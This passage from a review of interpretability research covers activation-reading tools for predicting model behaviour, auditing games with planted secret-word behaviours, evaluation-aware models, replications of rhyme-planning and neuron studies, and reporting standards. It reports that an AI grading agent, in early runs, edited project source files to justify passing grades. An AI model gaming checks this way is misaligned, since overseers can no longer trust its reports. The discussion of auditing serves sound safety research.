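| Plus SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved on the conversation alone, and two made Gemini's predictions significantly worse. The researchers also found no uplift on Qwen3-8B, where they tested only Opus as the predictor. Allowing more tool calls, showing more tokens, or having another AI model spend a night improving the prompts didn't help either. With Opus as the predictor on Gemma, the differences from the baseline across these tool settings ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. If these tools have any uplift here, it is very small.

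### Why the descriptions didn't help

The tools did affect the predictor's answers. With the NLA, Opus changed its yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually predicting that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

One such error involved a request about the streaming site Twitch. Gemma filled in the channel name "xqc", copying it from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one. The predictor therefore attributed the name to Gemma's knowledge of streamers and wrongly expected that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, it had leaned towards the right answer.

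The NLA usually described both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the resulting behaviour, but almost never how the two were connected. Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit statement of cause for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker hints of a causal link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the baseline's predictions raised AUROC by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated information the predictor already had from the conversation.

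The three tools show what an activation contains. None is designed to identify causes, but the claims are about what would happen if the prompt were different. Activations may not contain that information, in which case a tool would have to analyze the weights or circuits. Or activations may contain it, and current tools may fail to extract it.

The test also excludes many interpretability methods, including activation patching and steering, because predictors could read the model's activations but not change them. An agent that could change them might just run the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result therefore applies to tools that read activations and provides little evidence about circuit discovery. The highest achievable score is also unknown, since some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them.

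Predicting behaviour is a stand-in for the real use of these tools. Anyone who can run Gemma can rename the parameters and see what happens. Auditors need interpretability most when no such experiment can answer their question, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. A tool that fails on questions with checkable answers could still work on questions without them, but there would be little reason to trust it.

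Defenders of these tools often say they are better for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause and asked for five guesses. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts for every case and model. The test was small, and people who knew the answers wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. It still suggests that researchers should compare a tool's hypotheses with what a language model can guess without it.

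The same data was more useful for training. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model to predict how edits would change their own responses, and both came close to Opus on new claims. But Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B did, so the improvement doesn't show that a model can observe its own workings.

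### Why planted behaviours may be easier

Karvonen and colleagues contrast their result with auditing games, where the same kinds of tool have helped. They attribute the difference to planted behaviours often leaving something in the activations that doesn't belong there. For example, researchers have trained models to give clues about a secret word without saying it. An auditor can look for a concept that is active just before the model replies but appears nowhere in the conversation, and that concept is often the secret word. In the randomNum example, the cause is visible in the prompt, and the difficulty is knowing that it matters.

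The results on model organisms are consistent with this explanation, since activation oracles did much worse when training was less likely to leave such traces. But the contrast with planted behaviours is smaller than Karvonen and colleagues suggest. In AuditBench, SAEs helped little overall, even on planted behaviours, and white-box tools made the agent slightly worse on the models trained with KTO. The tasks also differ, because an AuditBench agent has to come up with the behaviour itself, whereas the predictor already knows the behaviour and judges a proposed cause.

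### Evidence from people

Both of these tests use AI agents as investigators, so neither shows whether a tool helps a person. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, estimated how often researchers check this. They searched a large database of publications and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Of these, 253 had a title or abstract that mentioned testing with people. The team read those papers and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had actually done so. (MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*, a news article from the team's own institution, gives 126.)

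The true share is probably higher. The search included phrases such as "user test" and "human evaluation" but not the common term "user study", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract used only that term. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would leave the figure at 7%, but they also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five evaluated their methods with users. Both figures cover explainable AI in general, with no separate rate for tools that examine a language model's activations.

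Many of the 128 studies are also weak evidence of uplift. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Others recruited students to judge tools meant for doctors or pilots. Many asked participants whether they found the system explainable, or which of two explanations they preferred when one was obviously bad. The answers show what people think of an explanation, but not whether it helps them predict the system's behaviour.

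## Independent re-runs of published findings and reporting rules

Researchers who doubt a published finding can rerun the original code to check whether the reported procedure produces the reported numbers, or repeat the study on other models to see how far the finding extends. They can also re-examine the same evidence, which may show that the interpretation was wrong even if all the numbers were correct.

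### Grading research by running its code

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that grades interpretability research by running its code. They tested it on 30 projects, only ten of which were published studies with code written by people. An AI research agent produced the other 20, of which half were attempts to replicate known results, such as the indirect object circuit, and half explored open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm.

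The grading agent answers a list of yes-or-no questions in three areas:

- **Coherence:** do the conclusions match the results, does the code follow the plan, and does the report give error bars or a statistical test?
- **Reproducibility:** does the code run and compute what it should, and does a fresh session that can't see the report get the same results?
- **Generalisability:** does the finding hold on a new model or new data?

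The agent graded each project three times, and a project passed a check only if it passed in all three runs. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. Code-quality checks failed 60% of the time. The most common consistency fault was missing error bars or significance tests. The published averages imply that at least 13 of the 30 projects had this fault.

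The 90% rate combines all 30 projects, and Bai and colleagues give no overall rate for the ten published studies, so it is not evidence that 90% of published findings can't be reproduced. The scoring is also strict. A project counts as a failure if it fails any of seven reproducibility checks in any of three runs, which gives it 21 chances to fail. One of the checks is for repetitive code, which needn't affect the results. If each check in each run carried an independent 10% risk of a false alarm, 89% of flawless projects would fail at least once. Errors in repeated runs are probably related, which would lower that figure, but the standard would still be harsh.

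In one case, running the code revealed an omission in the research agent's report. The agent had studied how a language model completes three-letter acronyms, and reported a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for its circuit. The grading agent got 0.72. Bai and colleagues looked for the cause and found a line of code that used only the first 20 examples, a limit the report didn't mention. The human grader had found no problem with the project.

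The omission is a fault, but the change from 0.66 to 0.72 isn't evidence against the circuit. If each example supplies one data point, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.66 from 20 examples runs from about 0.31 to 0.85. Without that interval, a grader can mistake sampling noise for a failed replication.

The faults in the published studies varied in seriousness. One study tested a method for removing concepts from language models, but its public code lacked the probing and attack experiments, so nobody could rerun them. Another study's notebook wouldn't open because it was missing a closing brace. A yes-or-no checklist counts both faults as failures without recording which is more serious.

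Three co-authors graded the same projects by hand. Each project had one grader and took 2.2 hours on average. The graders found 87 failures. The agent found 67 of these and another 51 that the graders had missed, usually in an hour or less per project. Its agreement with the graders was above 80%, but fell to about 45% on average in versions that couldn't see the code or couldn't run it. The agent also needs supervision, because in early runs it sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass. The team then restricted its access to them.

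### Repeating the poetry study

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model ended the next line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The team suppressed those features and injected one for "green" at different positions, and the ending changed only when they did this at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected planned word 70% of the time.

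Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the same kind of intervention on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Both studies found their features with cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict the output of a model's MLPs. Anthropic's model and transcoder are proprietary, and the original study also left out details that a replication needs:

- how strongly the team suppressed and injected features
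- how likely the injected word was without any intervention
- the numbers behind the interactive figures
- how much the result depended on the one feature they chose to inject.

In Jacopin's results, the best injection strength ranged from 1 to 25 across seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. In one combination, injecting a different feature for the same rhyme raised the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline. Even then, the target word's probability was only 0.009, so a large ratio can describe an effect too small to matter.

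Jacopin first used poems that stopped just before the last rhyming word. In all seven combinations, the intervention had an effect at exactly one position, giving the same single spike as Anthropic's graph of effect against position. But the spike was at the last token of the prompt in six combinations and one token earlier in the seventh, never at a line break. Only two combinations made the injected word likely enough to change the text, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85.

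In null tests, most random features also had their largest effect at the last token, though that effect was far weaker. The position of the spike therefore mainly shows where an intervention acts most directly on the next word. The spike's size is more informative, since neither random features nor a model with random weights produced one nearly as large as the two strongest results.

These prompts left the model almost nothing to plan, so Jacopin also ended them at the line break and had the model write the whole last line. On Gemma 2 2B, injecting "around" at the line break made the word appear first in 703 out of 720 lines. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which still ends with the rhyme the poem called for. The injection changed the next word but not the plan for the end of the line, if there was one.

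The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720. But Jacopin's preregistered measure also counted lines that repeated the injected word. Without the lines where "around" appeared before the last word, the count fell from 20 to 4. Jacopin devised this recount after seeing the data and labels it exploratory.

All these tests depended on finding the right features, and Jacopin's search had a known bias toward features that produce a word immediately. It could miss features that represent a plan. Anthropic's team had traced features back from a finished line, but the open transcoders had no tool for this, so Jacopin looked for features whose output resembled rhyming words.

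Activation patching avoids that problem. Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical except for the word ending the third line, and copied Gemma's activations at the line break from one poem to the other. Gemma's next line used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that chance could explain. Gemma used the rhyme its own poem called for only 28% of the time, so even a perfectly transferred plan might not have exceeded that rate, but the observed rate was below 1%.

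However, the patched poem still contained its original rhyming word, which the model could attend to while writing. The experiment therefore shows that the line break doesn't control the rhyme by itself, but it doesn't rule out that the line break holds a plan. The experiment also covers only Gemma, because the Llama model rhymed too rarely.

Jacopin concludes that the study reproduced the shape of Anthropic's curve but not the mechanism behind it, and doesn't treat this as a refutation. Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger than the open models and may plan rhymes even though they don't. Jacopin also cites a 2026 study by Hanna and Ameisen, who found rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and report that it strengthens with model size. Patching needs no transcoder, so researchers could use it to look for the smallest open model in which the line break affects the rhyme.

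### Rereading the cat-and-car neuron

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. Astral Codex Ten quotes the description in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. The neuron became a standard example of superposition, the theory that networks that are short of neurons store unrelated concepts in the same ones. If that is right, researchers have to untangle the concepts before they can study them, which is what sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to do.

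In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* described the best-known vision examples of superposition as errors. The essay, presented as a working hypothesis, argues that neurons group related things. A neuron may begin with one pattern and add related ones. For example, a language neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", the neuron looks arbitrary to anyone who hasn't followed its development.

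Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's account of reopening a familiar grid of images, wondering for a few seconds what they had in common, and seeing the V. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, pool-table corners and bullet-train noses also activate the neuron. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

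Head Topics also reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their shared feature. This is a weaker claim than that it detects only the shape. Neither version disputes what the 2020 paper observed about cats and cars, so rerunning the original code couldn't settle what the neuron detects.

A few striking examples can't settle it either, because someone looking for a V will find one in many photographs. A better test would use new images that separate the shape from the objects:

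| New images | Neuron detects V shapes | Neuron detects cats and cars | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and cars with a clear V | Strong response | Strong response | Strong response |
| Cats and cars without a V | Weak | Strong | Intermediate |
| Other objects with a clear V | Strong | Weak | Intermediate |
| Other objects without a V | Weak | Weak | Weak |

People who don't know how the neuron responds should sort the images, using a definition of "clear V" written in advance. The test should include cat legs, since they were in the original description and don't obviously form a V.

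Researchers should also measure how easily people find a theme where none exists. They could mix the top images of two unrelated neurons in one grid, present them as if they came from one neuron, and ask people what the images have in common. If people often give a convincing answer, recognising a V in a few seconds is weak evidence of a real theme.

The network's weights can also help test the V reading. It would be supported if the neuron mainly combines edges that meet at an angle, while separate inputs from detectors of cat parts and car parts would support the older reading. Cammarata makes a similar argument against another example from 2020, in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata reports that no later neuron takes that combination as input, so the network wasn't storing the car there for later use.

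Two follow-up studies from November 2026 apply stricter tests, though to neurons in language models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) test whether descriptions predict when neurons fire, using random directions as a baseline. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine what neurons add to a model's output and find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

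One of Shone and Dunlap's examples shows why the definition matters. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It has two unrelated functions if we judge it by its inputs rather than its output, but otherwise only one. Likewise, accepting that the InceptionV1 neuron responds to V shapes leaves open whether later layers use it as evidence of cats, cars or both.

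The same ambiguity affects the essay's broader figures. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, but says the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. Hindustan Times reports an estimate of about 70% for a sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, compared with 1.7% in 2023. The tools and the criteria both changed, so the increase doesn't measure how much better researchers understand the model. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely.

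### Continuous review

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed studies, from 2023 and 2024, that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. Readers had no agreed way to choose between them until a third study, in 2025, found that both were partly right but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare.

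Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform where researchers could post replications, negative results and criticisms of a paper at any time. It would also record which evidence and assumptions each claim depends on. Much of this material is now scattered across forums, chat servers and private messages. Over time, the community would turn the most useful points into guidelines that anyone could challenge, somewhat like a Wikipedia page.

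Jacopin's study shows how later criticism can improve a result. In an earlier version, Jacopin concluded that the small models improvise their rhymes, but the test used one prompt and 20 lines per condition, too few to rule out a substantial effect. A reviewer asked how large an effect the test could detect, which led to the much larger experiment and the more cautious conclusion. Jacopin also found that code behind an earlier paper read activations from the wrong place, and so reported rhyme features as active when their true activation was zero. A record of which findings depend on which would help readers find other claims that relied on that result.

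The platform is only a proposal, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it would need active participation to be useful. Replication takes time and earns less credit than a new finding, so researchers may not participate even if the platform is built.

### What each reporting rule would catch

Proposed reporting rules differ in what they cost and in which mistakes they reveal:

| Rule | Main cost | What it catches | What it can miss |
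|---|---|---|---|
| Report intervals | Little, if the data already exist | Differences that sampling noise could explain | Errors common to all the data |
| Report several seeds | Low for a quick analysis, high if each seed means retraining | Results that depend on one run | A bias that every run shares |
| State assumptions | Some thought and a few paragraphs | Conclusions that need more than the evidence provides | Assumptions that are stated but false |
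| Preregister | Planning time and some flexibility | Measures chosen after seeing the results | A bad measure chosen in advance |
| Publish null tests | Usually a few extra runs | Findings that also appear where there is nothing to find | Wrong descriptions of real structure |
| Release working code | Hours of preparation and checking | Missing experiments and undisclosed choices | A sound program for the wrong experiment |

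Stating assumptions is probably the most neglected of these. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the evidence to favour one explanation over its rivals. For example, Jacopin's feature tests are evidence against planning only if a plan would be visible in the features the search could find. Lin and Liu (May 2026) checked ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions. Some of the papers may include them elsewhere. With only ten papers, the 95% Wilson interval for the share with such a section would reach 28%, even if the sample were random.

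Preregistration would help most in studies with many possible measures. It didn't prevent Jacopin from choosing a flawed measure, but it lets readers see that the recount came later and compare both results. For the cat-and-car neuron, defining "clear V" in advance would likewise let readers see whether the definition changed later and compare the results.

Some proposals also set a pass mark, such as an overlap of 0.8 between circuits or the level of agreement required by the filability rule. Researchers can meet it with a vague claim or a short list of settings. Reporting the overlap, the chance level and the settings instead lets readers judge the result themselves.

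The main objection to these rules is that exploratory work needs freedom. Researchers often don't know what they are looking for until they find it, and a fixed plan could discourage them from following a surprising result. Cammarata's new interpretation began with a few seconds of looking at pictures, which no protocol would have required. Researchers also haven't agreed on what good practice is, so early rules could entrench bad habits.

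Lan and colleagues agree that a new field benefits from flexibility, but argue that interpretability now has enough experience to begin setting standards. They want guidelines to state only minimum requirements and to stay open to revision. They also say guidelines should never serve as a definitive test of quality, because a completed checklist can make work seem more rigorous than it is.

The rules can also depend on how researchers present a result. Someone exploring a network could skip preregistration and label the finding exploratory, as Jacopin did with the recount. But others may use a finding without regard to its label. Cammarata called the essay a working hypothesis, and thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who soon suggested that it might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Null tests and stated assumptions take little enough effort to expect even from exploratory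 work, and researchers can add both afterward.
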